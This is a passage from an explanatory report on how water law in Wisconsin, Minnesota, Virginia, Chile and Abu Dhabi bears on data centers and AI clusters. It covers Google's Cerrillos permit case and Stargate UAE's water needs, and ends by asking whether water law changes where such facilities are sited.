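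A western farm that wants to supply water to a data center must usually file a change application, which lets opponents object, as thousands did over Bar H Ranch's water in Utah. Wisconsin held its public hearing in 2018, when the expected customer was a screen manufacturer, and the state does not have to hold another for Microsoft.

Part of this contrast comes from who holds the permission, since a western city can also often supply a data center under its existing rights. The two systems differ more clearly in how they treat unused water. In many western states, an owner who left 99 percent of a water right unused for years could lose the unused part. Racine used about 1 percent of its diversion in 2025, but the Wisconsin DNR still listed the full 7 million gallons a day as available in April 2026.

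Racine has some control over new customers. Water projects in Mount Pleasant have needed approval from Racine's water commission, a finance committee and the city council. In 2024, the village's president complained that Racine had been holding up projects since August 2023, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. The council approved three water mains in September 2024, including one that would benefit Microsoft. Racine could therefore have delayed the campus, but its authority came from owning the pipes, not from the Compact.

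### Minnesota's permits for large data centers

Minnesota, another riparian state, gave its Department of Natural Resources a larger role in 2025. Large water users there already needed a permit from the department. Two new laws add requirements for data centers that would use more than 100 million gallons a year, according to Miller's *Water Law Changes Affect Data Centers*.

The first lets the department review a project before anyone applies for a permit. Its staff can ask the developer how much water the data center needs, where the water would come from and what quality or temperature the equipment requires, and must then reply in writing. A developer can learn that an aquifer is inadequate before committing to a design, but still needs a permit even if the reply is favorable.

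The second law requires the department to add conditions to the permit. The department must protect public health, safety and welfare, consider conservation measures such as closed-loop cooling, deal with conflicts between users and make sure someone tests the limits of the source. These conditions can apply to existing permits as well as new ones.

Unlike Idaho's ban on evaporative cooling, both laws cover data centers that buy water from a city. The department may have to put the conditions in the city's own permit. With similar laws, Wisconsin officials would have had a reason to ask about Microsoft's demand years before a lawsuit revealed it, if that demand was large enough for the laws to apply.

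Fairwater would not have been covered, because its projected use of 8.44 million gallons a year is about a twelfth of Minnesota's threshold. A cluster with cooling towers that used 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour would cross the threshold with only about 24 megawatts of computing. A cluster that used water at the rate of Fairwater's first phase could grow to about 13 gigawatts before the new requirements applied. The threshold gives developers a strong reason to use dry cooling, but the state's water agency may then have no early role in some of the largest AI projects.

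### Droughts without priority dates

Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, has no automatic system for dividing or cutting off water in a drought, according to Privette, Cai and colleagues in *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*. Users also can't count on a fixed amount. A landowner beside a river can sue a neighbor for unreasonable use, but the drought would probably be over before the case was resolved.

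Virginia has some control through permits, which it generally requires for non-agricultural users who take more than 10,000 gallons a day from a river above the tidal zone. It exempts withdrawals that began before 1989. This gives older users an advantage somewhat like seniority, although they cannot force newer users to stop withdrawing water. Groundwater users need permits only in designated areas, mainly in the east of the state.

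Most of Virginia's data centers buy water from utilities, so a utility's drought restrictions are likely to affect them before any dispute over riparian rights does. Loudoun County, the center of the industry, had mandatory restrictions during a months-long drought in 2024. Data centers there used about 899 million gallons of drinking water in 2023, and demand was highest in summer. A regional study cited by Privette and colleagues projects that data centers in the wider Washington area could consume 80.5 million gallons on a peak day by 2050, up from 14.3 million in 2025.

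Utilities and state officials need to know how much of this demand they can cut and how quickly. But Virginia has no public database of each data center's water use, and confidentiality terms often prevent utilities from disclosing it. Officials in western states can at least start with a list of water rights and their dates.

Minnesota law settles part of the problem by ranking water uses by purpose. Data centers are in the fifth priority class, with other industry, even if a city supplies them. Miller warns that their water use may be restricted in a shortage so that households and other higher-priority users have enough. Texas regulators had no authority to favor cities this way on the Brazos River. Because Minnesota's ranking depends on purpose, a data center there could not improve its position by taking over an older industrial permit, as a western developer might by buying a senior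 right.

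## Chile and the United Arab Emirates: court review and desalinated water

Unlike Minnesota, which ranks water uses by purpose, Chile has let owners trade permanent water rights since 1981, with little regard for how the water is used. In Abu Dhabi, the largest of the UAE's seven emirates, a big industrial customer seldom needs a water right. Nearly all the emirate's tap water comes from desalination plants, and a state company buys what they produce.

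Google planned to use groundwater to cool a data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. It was an ordinary cloud facility, not a frontier AI cluster. La Batalla, a local news site, says Google's data centers keep services such as search, Gmail and YouTube running. Stargate UAE is a very large AI cluster in Abu Dhabi that the local company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

### Chile's market in water rights

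The 1981 Water Code, a law of Chile's military government, separated water rights from land. An owner can sell, lease or mortgage a right, and the constitution protects it as property. Each right specifies a flow, usually in liters per second. The code required the state's water directorate, the Dirección General de Aguas, to grant free, permanent rights if water was available and the grant would not harm existing holders. Applicants did not have to explain how they would use the water. Since 2005, applicants for large amounts have had to justify them, and owners have generally had to pay a yearly fee for unused rights.

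When a river in Chile runs short, holders of permanent rights share the water in proportion to what each owns, regardless of how old their rights are. Buying an older permanent right would therefore give a company no priority in Chile, whereas buying an older right in New Mexico could.

Congress changed the code in 2022. New rights now last up to 30 years, and the directorate can decline to renew them if the owner has not used the water or the source is in danger. Drinking water and sanitation have priority when the state grants rights or restricts their use. Rights granted before the reform remain permanent, but an owner can lose one by leaving it unused. For rights to consume water, this takes five years from when the right is first listed as subject to the fee.

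The reform therefore makes new rights less attractive than old ones. The difference hardly matters in central Santiago, because the directorate had stopped granting new groundwater rights there before the reform passed.

### Google's 169 liters per second

Google already held water rights through its subsidiary Dataluna. They came from four older rights to the Santiago Central aquifer, according to a ruling by Chile's Second Environmental Court (Segundo Tribunal Ambiental, 2024). In 2019, the water directorate authorized Dataluna to take the water from three wells on the Cerrillos site instead. Before approving such a move, the directorate must check that the new wells have enough water and that pumping there will not harm other people's rights. The process resembles a change application in the western United States.

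The directorate had restricted new rights in the aquifer since 2005. In November 2019 it banned them because existing commitments exceeded what the aquifer could sustain. Neither measure affected Google's older rights.

According to the court, Google's consultants used 169 liters per second as the maximum flow in a 30-year model of the aquifer. News reports usually give that figure as the data center's actual use, which would come to about 5.3 billion liters (4,300 acre-feet) a year, but average use would probably have been much lower. Google's later design for the site, also priced at $200 million, has about 120 megawatts of backup generators. If the original was a similar size, evaporating about 50 liters per second would have removed all its heat, and the cooling towers would have needed somewhat more water to flush out minerals.

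Even the lower figure is a large demand on a shrinking aquifer. Chilean law requires an environmental review for many projects, regardless of who owns the water. Google submitted a declaration, a shorter review open only to projects without significant environmental effects, so it had to show that its project would have none. Residents asked for a public participation process in August 2019, but the authorities rejected the request as late.

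The water directorate objected for months. On January 31, 2020, it wrote that Google's model had left out the water that directly recharges the aquifer. It also said it could not rule out that the predicted 60-centimeter drop in water levels was significant. The Environmental Assessment Service, which runs the reviews, asked the directorate to clarify its position. On February 7, the directorate replied that the project would probably have no effect on the aquifer. A regional commission approved the data center on February 24.

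The directorate now argued that moving the wells would not increase total pumping if the earlier owners had been pumping the full amount elsewhere in the aquifer. As evidence that they had, it noted that nobody had paid the fee for unused rights on this water since 2007. Past use was also in question at the sod farm in New Mexico and the Bar H Ranch in Utah, where meters or crop records could help establish it. A fee record is much weaker evidence, because Chile has generally charged the fee when an owner lacks the equipment to take the water, so an owner with a working well and an idle pump would not have paid it either. The directorate conceded that its analysis would be incomplete without field evidence from before the move, and that water levels in neighbors' wells near the site would drop.

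### One resident's lawsuit

The district government and a group of residents challenged the approval in the environmental court. Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024) describes an outcry over the possible effect on the capital's parched aquifer.

In February 2022, while the case was pending, Google proposed to replace the cooling towers with air-cooled chillers and stop using the wells. The assessment service decided in June that the change did not need a new review. The district government and 13 of the 14 residents then withdrew their cases, leaving only Claudia Fuentes Lizama, according to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos Google Data Center v Evaluation Commission*. Google argued that she lacked a sufficient interest in the case, partly because she had moved to another district, and that the dispute over water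 was moot.

The court ruled for her on the aquifer on February 26, 2024. It held that the June 2022 decision had not changed the original permit, which still allowed cooling towers, so Google could have gone back to them. The court also found that the directorate had contradicted itself. In 2019 it had written that owning a water right does not excuse a project from studying its effects, but it later relied on the history of the rights instead of an adequate study.

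Central Chile had been in drought for more than a decade, and in the best-known part of the ruling, the court said that the review should have considered how climate change would affect the aquifer in the worst case. The assessment service had replied that environmental rules did not cover climate change. The judges accepted that no law or regulation required such an analysis, but relied on the principles of prevention and precaution and on a 2021 Supreme Court decision that called for reviews to consider every relevant factor.

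The court's ruling rested only partly on climate change. The evidence about past pumping and neighbors' wells also had gaps, which were serious regardless of future rainfall because the aquifer was already closed to new rights. On climate change, though, Google could reasonably complain that the court had held it to a requirement nobody had written down in 2020.

The court annulled part of the permit but did not cancel the water rights or ban a data center on the site. It sent the review back to an earlier stage, told officials to consider a possible change of cooling system, and barred construction until Google obtained a supplementary approval. Google instead gave up the 2020 permit in September 2024 and said it would start again with a new cooling design, according to Knobloch's *Potential environmental impact*.

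Google proposed air cooling two years before the ruling, although some accounts, such as Belaich (2026) in *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile*, present it as a response to the ruling. The lawsuits and local opposition may well have prompted the proposal, much as Tucson's refusal preceded Project Blue's similar redesign. The ruling itself ended the old permit and made the company start over.

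### The same site without an environmental review

Google returned with the redesigned project in June 2026. By then Chile had made it easier for data centers to avoid environmental review. Roa Núñez (2026), in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*, traces the change to a decree that President Gabriel Boric's environment ministry published on January 21. The decree raised the amount of fuel a site could store without a review and exempted short power lines.

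On October 16, the assessment service decided that the new project did not need a review. According to OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026), the 23-hectare site will have 63 air-cooling units that consume no water.

| What can trigger a review | Before January 2026 | Since the decree | Google's new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel storage | More than 80 tonnes | More than 1,000 tonnes | 695.9 tonnes |
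| Power line | Above 23 kilovolts | Above 23 kilovolts and longer than 2 kilometers | 400 meters long |
| Power generation | More than 3 megawatts | No change | 120.25 megawatts, which the service did not count because it is for backup |

The project would store almost nine times as much diesel as the old limit allowed, so the outcome depended on the decree. In August, several Chilean groups and two foreign university law clinics asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to seek an explanation from Chile's government. They argued that data centers store fuel but do not produce it, and that the decree had raised only the storage limits. A request from the commission for information would not by itself stop construction.

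The groups also point out that the environmental court had found a consultation like the one Google used in 2026 inadequate for the original project. That precedent is of limited help to them because the question in 2024 was whether a consultation could repair a completed but faulty review, while the question in 2026 was whether a new project needed a review at all. Their better argument is that officials should not treat the project as new, because it has the same owner, land and budget as the one the court stopped.

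Air cooling removes most of the original objection, since a data center that evaporates no water can hardly drain an aquifer. Some risk to the groundwater remains, because the site would hold about 814,000 liters of diesel above an aquifer that the court considered highly vulnerable. El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026) reports that opponents raised possible diesel contamination, noise and heat with a committee of Santiago's regional council in November. A review would have let them question Google's plans for all three, whereas a consultation relies on the company's own information and gives the public no role.

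Other districts now regard Cerrillos as a warning. CNN Chile's *No queremos que en Puente Alto ocurra lo mismo que en Cerrillos* reports that the mayor of Puente Alto, on the southern edge of Santiago, has demanded a full study of a data center proposed there. The national government, meanwhile, has set up a permanent working group to speed up investment in data centers. Chile has 36 operating and 34 planned, mostly around Santiago, according to Belaich.

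The switch to air cooling also doesn't guarantee that the water stays underground. If Google still owns its water rights, it can sell them to someone who will pump. The 2022 reform gives the company some reason to sell, because unused rights could eventually lapse. The aquifer would gain from the redesign in the long run only if the rights lapsed or Google gave them up, and the state did not then grant the water to someone else.

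### Who controls water in Abu Dhabi

The UAE constitution makes natural resources the public property of the emirate where they lie. Under a 2016 Abu Dhabi law, groundwater belongs to the emirate even when it lies under private land. Anyone who wants to drill a well or use its water needs a permit from the Environment Agency – Abu Dhabi. Farms have long pumped far more groundwater than rain replaces, and much of what remains is salty, so the aquifers would be a poor supply for a large cluster even if the agency allowed their use.

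Desalination plants supply water to the UAE's cities. In Abu Dhabi, the state-owned Emirates Water and Electricity Company buys water from the plants under long contracts. Many of the plants belong to joint ventures between state-controlled companies, such as the utility TAQA, and foreign investors. Other state-controlled companies carry the water to customers. Investors can therefore own part of a plant without deciding who receives its water.

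Syed and colleagues put desalination's share of the UAE's drinking water at 42 percent. That figure makes more sense as a share of all the water the country uses, since most households drink desalinated water while farms depend heavily on wells.

A data center in Abu Dhabi is a utility customer, like most American ones, but its supplier does not depend on a river right that a farmer downstream can challenge. The state can meet new demand without displacing an existing user if it is willing to build more desalination capacity. In a shortage, however, the data center has no priority date or proportional share to rely on. The government controls the supply and would decide how much the data center received, and households would presumably come first.

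### How much water Stargate UAE could need

Syed and colleagues use the name Stargate UAE for a campus of up to 5 gigawatts with 2.5 million Nvidia chips. In their May 2025 announcement, the project's partners used the name only for a 1-gigawatt cluster within that campus, and expected its first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026.

The announcement listed nuclear, solar and gas power for the campus but did not describe how the campus would release its heat outdoors. The Nvidia GB300 systems planned for the first phase use liquid cooling at the chips, which could be paired with either cooling towers or dry coolers outside.

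For a sense of the range, Syed and colleagues modeled a much smaller, hypothetical cluster in the UAE. It has 1,024 of Nvidia's older H100 chips in 128 servers, each drawing its maximum 10.2 kilowatts. The calculation for evaporative cooling is:

128 servers × 10.2 kilowatts = about 1,306 kilowatts

1,306 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 3.0 liters per kilowatt-hour = about 34.3 million liters a year

With immersion cooling, which submerges the servers in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity, the estimate falls to 0.57 million liters, or about 0.05 liters per kilowatt-hour. The model assumes that the chips run at full power all year. Its water rates come from published research because the cluster does not exist. The rate of 3.0 liters per kilowatt-hour is the top of the range for hot climates. At 1.8 liters, the bottom of that range, the cluster would use 20.6 million liters.

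As with any closed loop, the low figure depends on releasing the heat outdoors with almost no evaporation. Syed and colleagues note that XDS Datacentres has installed immersion cooling that uses no cooling water in Riyadh and Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. This shows that water-free cooling is possible in Gulf heat, but not what it would cost at a gigawatt. Temperatures at the Abu Dhabi site can reach 50°C, which is too hot for dry coolers alone, so refrigeration machines would have to run on many summer days.

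Applying the same rates to larger clusters gives these yearly totals, with the size measured by computing power alone:

| Computing power | At 3.0 liters per kWh | At 1.8 liters per kWh | At 0.05 liters per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.31 MW, the model's cluster | 34.3 million liters | 20.6 million | 0.57 million |
| 200 MW | 5.3 billion | 3.2 billion | 88 million |
| 1 GW | 26.3 billion | 15.8 billion | 438 million |
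| 5 GW | 131 billion | 79 billion | 2.2 billion |

The small cluster's water use is less alarming than Syed and colleagues suggest. They equate its 34.3 million liters a year with the daily needs of 940 people, or 100 liters per person per day. But they also report that people in the UAE use more than 500 liters a day, and at that rate the water would supply fewer than 190 residents. A 5-gigawatt campus using 3.0 liters per kilowatt-hour would need far more, about 360,000 cubic meters a day. That is around 40 percent of the capacity of Abu Dhabi's Taweelah plant, one of the largest reverse-osmosis plants in the world.

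### Paying for water with electricity

Desalination lets newcomers get water even where the river basin is fully allocated, because no earlier users have priority over seawater. But the developer or the state has to pay for the energy, plants and pipelines.

The energy is surprisingly modest. A reverse-osmosis plant forces seawater through membranes and uses roughly 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter. For 1 gigawatt of computing at the highest water rate, the higher figure gives:

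26.3 million cubic meters × 4 kilowatt-hours = about 105 million kilowatt-hours a year

105 million kilowatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours = about 12 megawatts on average

That is 1.2 percent of the computing load. Older desalination plants that boil seawater need much more energy. At the equivalent of 15 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter, the average power demand would be about 45 megawatts.

Dry cooling might use more electricity than either. If the cluster's total power with evaporative cooling were 1.2 times its computing load, dry cooling would need another 77 to 122 megawatts, based on the annual gap between Han and colleagues' two Nevada sites. Abu Dhabi's hot, humid summers make this comparison uncertain, because humidity makes cooling towers less effective and extreme heat does the same to dry coolers. Still, an operator trying to save electricity could sensibly choose cooling towers and desalinated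 water.

This weakens one of Syed and colleagues' main concerns, a feedback loop in which cooling requires desalination, which uses more energy and produces more emissions. The loop exists, and they are right that an account of a Gulf cluster should include it, but desalination uses little energy compared with the cluster itself. The power plants also add less to freshwater demand than inland American ones do, because plants on the coast can use seawater for cooling.

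Dependence on the coast is the more serious drawback. In 2008 and 2009, an algal bloom in the Gulf forced several desalination plants in the region to shut down, some for weeks. An oil spill or a military attack could do the same with little warning. Users of the Colorado River, by comparison, usually have months of warning of a drought.

Abu Dhabi has prepared for such a failure by storing about 26 million cubic meters of desalinated water beneath the Liwa desert. The reserve is meant to supply up to a million people for about 90 days. A 1-gigawatt cluster evaporating 3.0 liters per kilowatt-hour would use about the same amount in a year, so the government would have good reason to cut off the cluster's water in a long emergency. The cluster could keep running without that water if it had enough dry coolers and refrigeration and still had power, but the same disaster might also affect coastal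 power plants.

### Why Abu Dhabi?

The published case for Stargate UAE is based on factors other than water. The UAE had just completed four nuclear reactors at Barakah, with about 5.6 gigawatts of capacity, and has plentiful gas and sunshine. Abu Dhabi's state-backed funds can finance projects that would strain most private developers, and one of them, MGX, was already an investor in OpenAI's Stargate program in the United States. The partners unveiled the campus during President Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, as part of a wider agreement that set security conditions on American chip exports.

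Water does not explain the choice of Abu Dhabi well. It would be a poor choice for operators who wanted abundant fresh water, since Syed and colleagues cite a water-stress score of 4.82 out of 5 for the UAE. If the operators use dry cooling at about 0.05 liters per kilowatt-hour, 1 gigawatt of computing would need about 355 acre-feet a year, which they could probably obtain in many places with much stricter law. Water would have mattered more to the decision only if they had planned to use cooling towers, and even then Abu Dhabi's advantage would have been its ability to build desalination plants.

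The lack of private water rights may still have sped up the Abu Dhabi project, because G42 did not have to buy a farm's water right and defend a change application. Google submitted the Cerrillos project for review in 2019 and was still working through procedural requirements on the same land in late 2026, while the Abu Dhabi partners expected to go from announcement to a running first phase in about a year and a half. But Abu Dhabi's government also controls the land, the electricity supply and much of the capital, so a different groundwater law would probably have made little difference to the schedule.

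## Has water law changed where clusters are built?

None of the nine large projects in the table has moved to another site because of a decision about water. Disputes over water have mostly changed the projects' cooling systems and schedules. The entries describe each project in early December 2026.

| Project | Who controlled the water | Decision | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | A landowner with a 1971 right, supervised by the state engineer | Emergency well allowed; one court challenge failed and another is pending | Same site; lost the new well for 25 days; a different power plant cut planned water use |
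| Stratos, Utah | A ranch with old rights, supervised by the state engineer | Two applications withdrawn, a third pending | Same site; smaller, and waiting; water request implies mostly dry cooling |
| Imperial Valley data center, California | An irrigation district | River water refused; lawsuit pending | Same site; waiting, partly for an environmental review |
| Project Blue, Arizona | The city of Tucson, then holders of groundwater rights | City supply refused; state approved two wells | Same site; switched to air cooling; expected operator left |
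| Abilene, Texas | The city of Abilene | City supplied water to fill the loops | No known change; the design already used dry cooling |
| Fermi America, Texas | The city of Amarillo | Supply contract approved | Same site; still needs more water or much drier cooling |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | The city of Racine | Supply approved | No known change; first building open |
| Google in Cerrillos, Chile | Google, which owned the rights | Court annulled part of the permit; a redesigned project needed no review | Same site; years of delay; switched to air cooling |
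| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | The emirate's government | No known dispute | No known change |

Water law has affected the four confirmed AI clusters among these projects (Project Jupiter, Abilene, Fairwater and Stargate UAE) less than most of the others. The clearest changes of cooling system, near Tucson and in Cerrillos, came at projects planned mainly for ordinary cloud computing. Oracle, Crusoe and Microsoft had already chosen closed loops for their AI clusters, partly because AI chips increasingly need liquid cooling anyway. They may also have chosen them because they expected trouble over water. If so, water law influenced their designs in a way that doesn't appear in permit files.

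Both outright refusals came from local water suppliers run by elected officials: Tucson's city council and the Imperial Irrigation District. No state water agency has issued a final rejection of any of the nine projects. The two refusals had different results because Project Blue's developer could turn to private groundwater rights after Tucson refused, while the Imperial district controls its valley's only source of fresh water. A supplier's refusal is most likely to stop a project when nobody else can sell the developer water and the developer cannot or will not switch to dry cooling.

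Amazon's departure from Project Blue is the closest of these cases to a relocation. If Amazon left because of the air cooling, Tucson's refusal moved some of the company's computing elsewhere, but a map of data centers would not show this because the campus stayed where it was.

### Where the water-stress figures come from

Articles about data centers often repeat the claim that 38 percent of existing American data centers, and two-thirds of those built or begun since 2022, are in areas of high water stress, where demand takes up a large share of the renewable supply. Gravel2Gavel gives both figures without a source.

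The two-thirds figure comes from a 2025 Bloomberg investigation. *Techniques for Investigating Data Centers*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), explains the method. Bloomberg data reporter Leonardo Nicoletti took the locations of about 8,000 existing and planned data centers worldwide from the research firm DC Byte. He compared them with a World Resources Institute map and gave each data center the highest water-stress score within 30 miles.

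Each data center gets the highest score within a circle of about 2,800 square miles, so one beside a large river could get the score of a dry basin 25 miles away. The wide circle is partly justified because utilities often bring in water from a distance, but taking the highest score in it can only raise the result. The two-thirds figure is better read as the share of new data centers in or near a stressed area.

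The origin of the 38 percent figure is unclear. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a 2024 study by Planet Tracker, a financial think tank, for a lower figure of nearly one-third. Planet Tracker's *AI needs to reduce its water dependency* gives 38.5 percent as the American share of the world's data centers (2,928 of 7,597). Someone may have confused the two statistics, or the match may be a coincidence. S&P Global's *Beneath the surface water stress in data centers* puts 43 percent of 9,055 data centers worldwide in areas of high water stress.

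These figures come from different methods, so they don't show that the share in stressed areas has doubled from one-third to two-thirds. Cooley and Shimabuku conclude more modestly that water does not seem to be a major factor in choosing sites. That is reasonable, but the figures can't establish it without an estimate of where data centers would have been built under looser water law. If 80 percent of new data centers would have gone to stressed areas, a result of two-thirds would mean that the law had kept many of them away.

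Water stress is also a poor measure of legal difficulty. A developer in a stressed western basin may find a farmer willing to sell an old water right. But in Newton County, Georgia, where rain is plentiful, the utility told a developer it had no water to spare.

### A study of 472 large data centers

Guidi and Dominici mapped 472 American hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that serve cloud and AI companies, for the year ending in March 2026. They matched each site with its river basin and regional grid. They then estimated its electricity use from its power capacity, and its cooling water from its electricity use:

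20,041 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.66 average load = about 116 billion kilowatt-hours

116 billion kilowatt-hours ÷ 1.25 × 0.8 liters = about 74 billion liters

Dividing by 1.25 removes the electricity used for cooling and other overhead. The grid's power plants consumed another 226 billion liters of water to supply the sites, about three times what the sites used directly. Direct use was spread fairly widely, with 16 of the 85 river basins accounting for 51 percent of it. Indirect use was more concentrated, with three of the 24 grid regions accounting for 59 percent.

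The study shows where the data centers are, but not whether water law has changed how they cool their equipment. Most operators do not publish water use for each site, so Guidi and Dominici applied the same 0.8 liters per kilowatt-hour to every site. An air-cooled site in Arizona and one with cooling towers in Virginia therefore get the same estimate of water use per kilowatt-hour. The estimated total for direct water use ranges from 17 billion to 160 billion liters, depending on assumptions about load and efficiency.

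The capacity figures don't depend on that assumption. Arizona has 835 megawatts at these sites, more than Georgia's 699, and Nevada has 375, nearly as much as North Carolina. Scarce water and strict rights have not kept large data centers out of the desert. But Virginia and Ohio together have about a third of the national total, and we can't tell from the study how many more data centers would have gone west if water had been easier to get there.

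### How much water data centers use nationally

The most widely cited national estimates come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center. Anderson and Stellato report its figures for 2014 and 2023:

| Period | Direct use, billion gallons | Indirect use, billion gallons | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5.6 | Not given | All US data centers |
| 2023 | 17.4 | 211 | All US data centers |
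| Year to March 2026 | 20 | 60 | The 472 sites in Guidi and Dominici |
| 2028, projected | 16 to 33 | Not given | Hyperscale sites only |

Anderson and Stellato give 32.8 billion gallons as a projection for all data centers in 2028. *The Intersection of Data Center Development, Water Availability, and Environmental Justice* (Stewart-Frey, Guingona and colleagues, 2026) quotes the laboratory's range as 60 to 124 billion liters for hyperscale sites. The top of that range is 32.8 billion gallons.

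The two estimates of indirect use differ by a factor of more than three, partly because the laboratory also counted smaller data centers. Another reason is probably the treatment of evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, which ITIF identifies as the main reason the laboratory's rate is so much higher than older federal rates. Masanet found that ordinary differences in study design could change an American estimate by a factor of about 24.

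These totals are small compared with the farm water in the western cases. American data centers directly used about 53,000 acre-feet in total in 2023, less than 2 percent of the Imperial Irrigation District's annual limit. ITIF estimates that their direct and indirect use together is less than 1 percent of national water consumption.

Data centers' peak-day demand on pipes and treatment plants is large relative to existing capacity. Their direct water use in 2023 averaged 48 million gallons a day, but Han and colleagues estimate that they could need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity through 2030. That would fall to 227 to 604 million if the industry cut its water use per unit of electricity by 10 percent a year. For comparison, New York City's supply averages about 1,000 million gallons a day. A developer is therefore more likely to run into a shortage of local capacity than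 a national shortage of water.

### Ten data centers and their utilities

Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, measured that local burden at ten American sites. Their index divides the water a data center consumes on its peak day by the most its utility can deliver in a day:

burden = (average daily withdrawal ÷ utility's daily capacity) × share consumed × peak-day multiplier

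At Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, with water in millions of liters a day, the result is:

(4.81 ÷ 17.4) × 0.77 × 6.3 = 1.34, or 134 percent

Google's data center in Henderson, Nevada, the driest of the ten places, has the lowest burden, at 0.2 percent, because it draws on the huge water system that serves the Las Vegas area. Akinade and colleagues separately calculated a burden of about 1.9 percent for Northern Virginia, where data centers use some 15 million gallons on a peak day and three large utilities can deliver more than 800 million.

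Akinade and colleagues got the 134 percent by dividing the campus's future peak demand by the utility's present capacity. That demand works out to 30.3 million liters (8 million gallons) a day, the amount Lebanon's utility plans to supply from 2031. Dividing by the larger supply planned for the development, they get 25 percent. The index also leaves out water that the site returns to the sewer, which the utility still has to deliver. Counting everything the campus withdraws would raise the two figures to 174 and 32 percent.

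Many of the inputs are assumptions, including a default peak-day multiplier for six of the ten sites and a default share consumed for four. Akinade and colleagues also project when each site will exceed its utility's capacity, assuming that the site's use grows 13 percent a year and the utility never expands. They expect Microsoft's Wisconsin campus to do so by 2035. This is hard to believe, since their own figure for its peak-day consumption is about 2 million liters, or 3.4 percent of what Racine pumps on an average day. Ten years of growth at 13 percent would raise that share to just under 12 percent.

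The same data center can overwhelm a small town's water system but have little effect on a large one. This general finding is more reliable than the individual numbers. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer large utilities, but they can often find one without leaving the state.

### The case that water law steers siting

Irrigation districts, cities and state agencies can all refuse water to developers or make them wait for it. A developer whose data center needs evaporative cooling then has to build elsewhere. Akinade and colleagues list as blocked the project that Newton County could not supply with water.

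Delay alone may cause a state to lose a project. Abilene's first phase had power about 15 months after construction began, while Utah's state engineer can take up to 18 months to rule on an application to change a water right. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, so a company choosing between two otherwise similar sites has a strong reason to avoid the one with an unresolved water case. Water system upgrades can cause similar problems. Port Washington, Wisconsin, had less than 2 million gallons a day to spare when a request for 1.2 million gallons a day led to an upgrade costing more than $100 million.

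Developers can also reject a site before anyone outside the company hears of it. Pillsbury lawyers write in Gravel2Gavel that project teams now check the age, transferability and reliability of water rights while choosing a site. These lawyers sell advice on water rights, so they have an interest in calling them decisive. Still, such checks are ordinary caution for an investment of billions of dollars, and they would keep the worst sites from being publicly proposed.

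Akinade and colleagues go further and call water infrastructure an "active constraint" on where data centers can be built. They say that developers facing limits in Virginia are expanding toward the Great Lakes. But Virginia also has trouble supplying enough electricity, so such a shift would not by itself show that water was the cause. Of the eleven constraints in their table, one is the blocked project in Georgia, none is a relocation, and the rest are mainly delays, costs, reporting rules and changes in cooling methods. Southern Nevada, for instance, has banned evaporative cooling in new developments. Google switched a planned data center in Uruguay to air cooling after the country's worst drought in seven decades and public opposition to the project's expected use of 7.6 million liters of drinking water a day.

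In three months of early 2026, developers delayed or abandoned more than $130 billion of data center projects, more than in all of 2025, according to ITIF. Water was only one of many reasons, and ITIF calls it a convenient hook for people who oppose data centers or AI on other grounds. Water law still matters because opponents who mainly dislike the noise or secrecy may be able to stop a project by challenging its water permit, if that is the only permit they can contest.

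### The case that it does not

Most developers can keep a site they want by using dry cooling, buying an old water right from a farm, or buying water from a city. Water law would force a developer to move only if it blocked all three options.

The price of water also gives developers little reason to leave dry areas. Suppose a 1-gigawatt cluster with cooling towers uses 12,800 acre-feet of water a year and pays $2,000 per acre-foot, or about $26 million. If its total electricity use is 1.2 times its computing load, and electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, its annual power bill is about $736 million. Moving to a site where electricity is a quarter of a cent cheaper per kilowatt-hour would save enough to cover the entire water bill. Michelle Ma, who worked on the Bloomberg investigation, told journalists that developers care far more about cheap, clean energy than about water, and that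 the sunniest places also tend to be the driest.

Dry cooling strengthens this argument over time. As chips become able to run with warmer coolant, a desert site with cheap solar power and a fast grid connection loses much of its main disadvantage. Companies may then build more clusters in areas of high water stress while using less water in them, and the two-thirds figure would keep rising without any new conflict over rights.

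The second case is more convincing for large AI clusters. They can usually run with little water, and a company that has found a gigawatt of available power will accept considerable expense to keep it. Water law still matters to an operator that has standardized on evaporative cooling, as Amazon may have shown in Tucson. It can also affect which town or utility a developer deals with within a region it has already chosen for its power. That effect may grow as more data centers are built in rural areas, where water systems tend to be small. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Pew study in which 87 percent of existing data centers were in urban areas but more than two-thirds of planned ones were in rural areas.

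### The sites nobody announced

Almost all of this evidence comes from projects that became public, which are a biased sample. Suppose developers consider 100 sites, quietly drop 20 because of strict water law, and announce projects at the other 80. Three of those projects later move after disputes over water. Anyone studying only the announced projects would conclude that water law had moved fewer than 4 percent of them, when it had ruled out 23 of the 100 sites.

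News coverage creates the opposite bias. Reporters write about lawsuits and angry council meetings, but seldom about a data center that signs an ordinary contract with a large utility. A collection of well-known disputes will therefore exaggerate how often water causes trouble, even though it leaves out the sites that developers dropped in private.

The best evidence would be developers' own lists of candidate sites, with the reason for each rejection. Companies keep these lists secret, though parts sometimes become public, as when a 2023 county document named other possible locations for Project Blue. Water utilities could partly fill the gap by publishing every large request for service, including those that never led to a contract. Researchers could then compare these requests with applications to connect to the power grid. A developer that kept its place in the grid queue after a utility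 refused it water probably changed its cooling method. If it dropped both the water request and the grid application, water is a plausible reason for the move.

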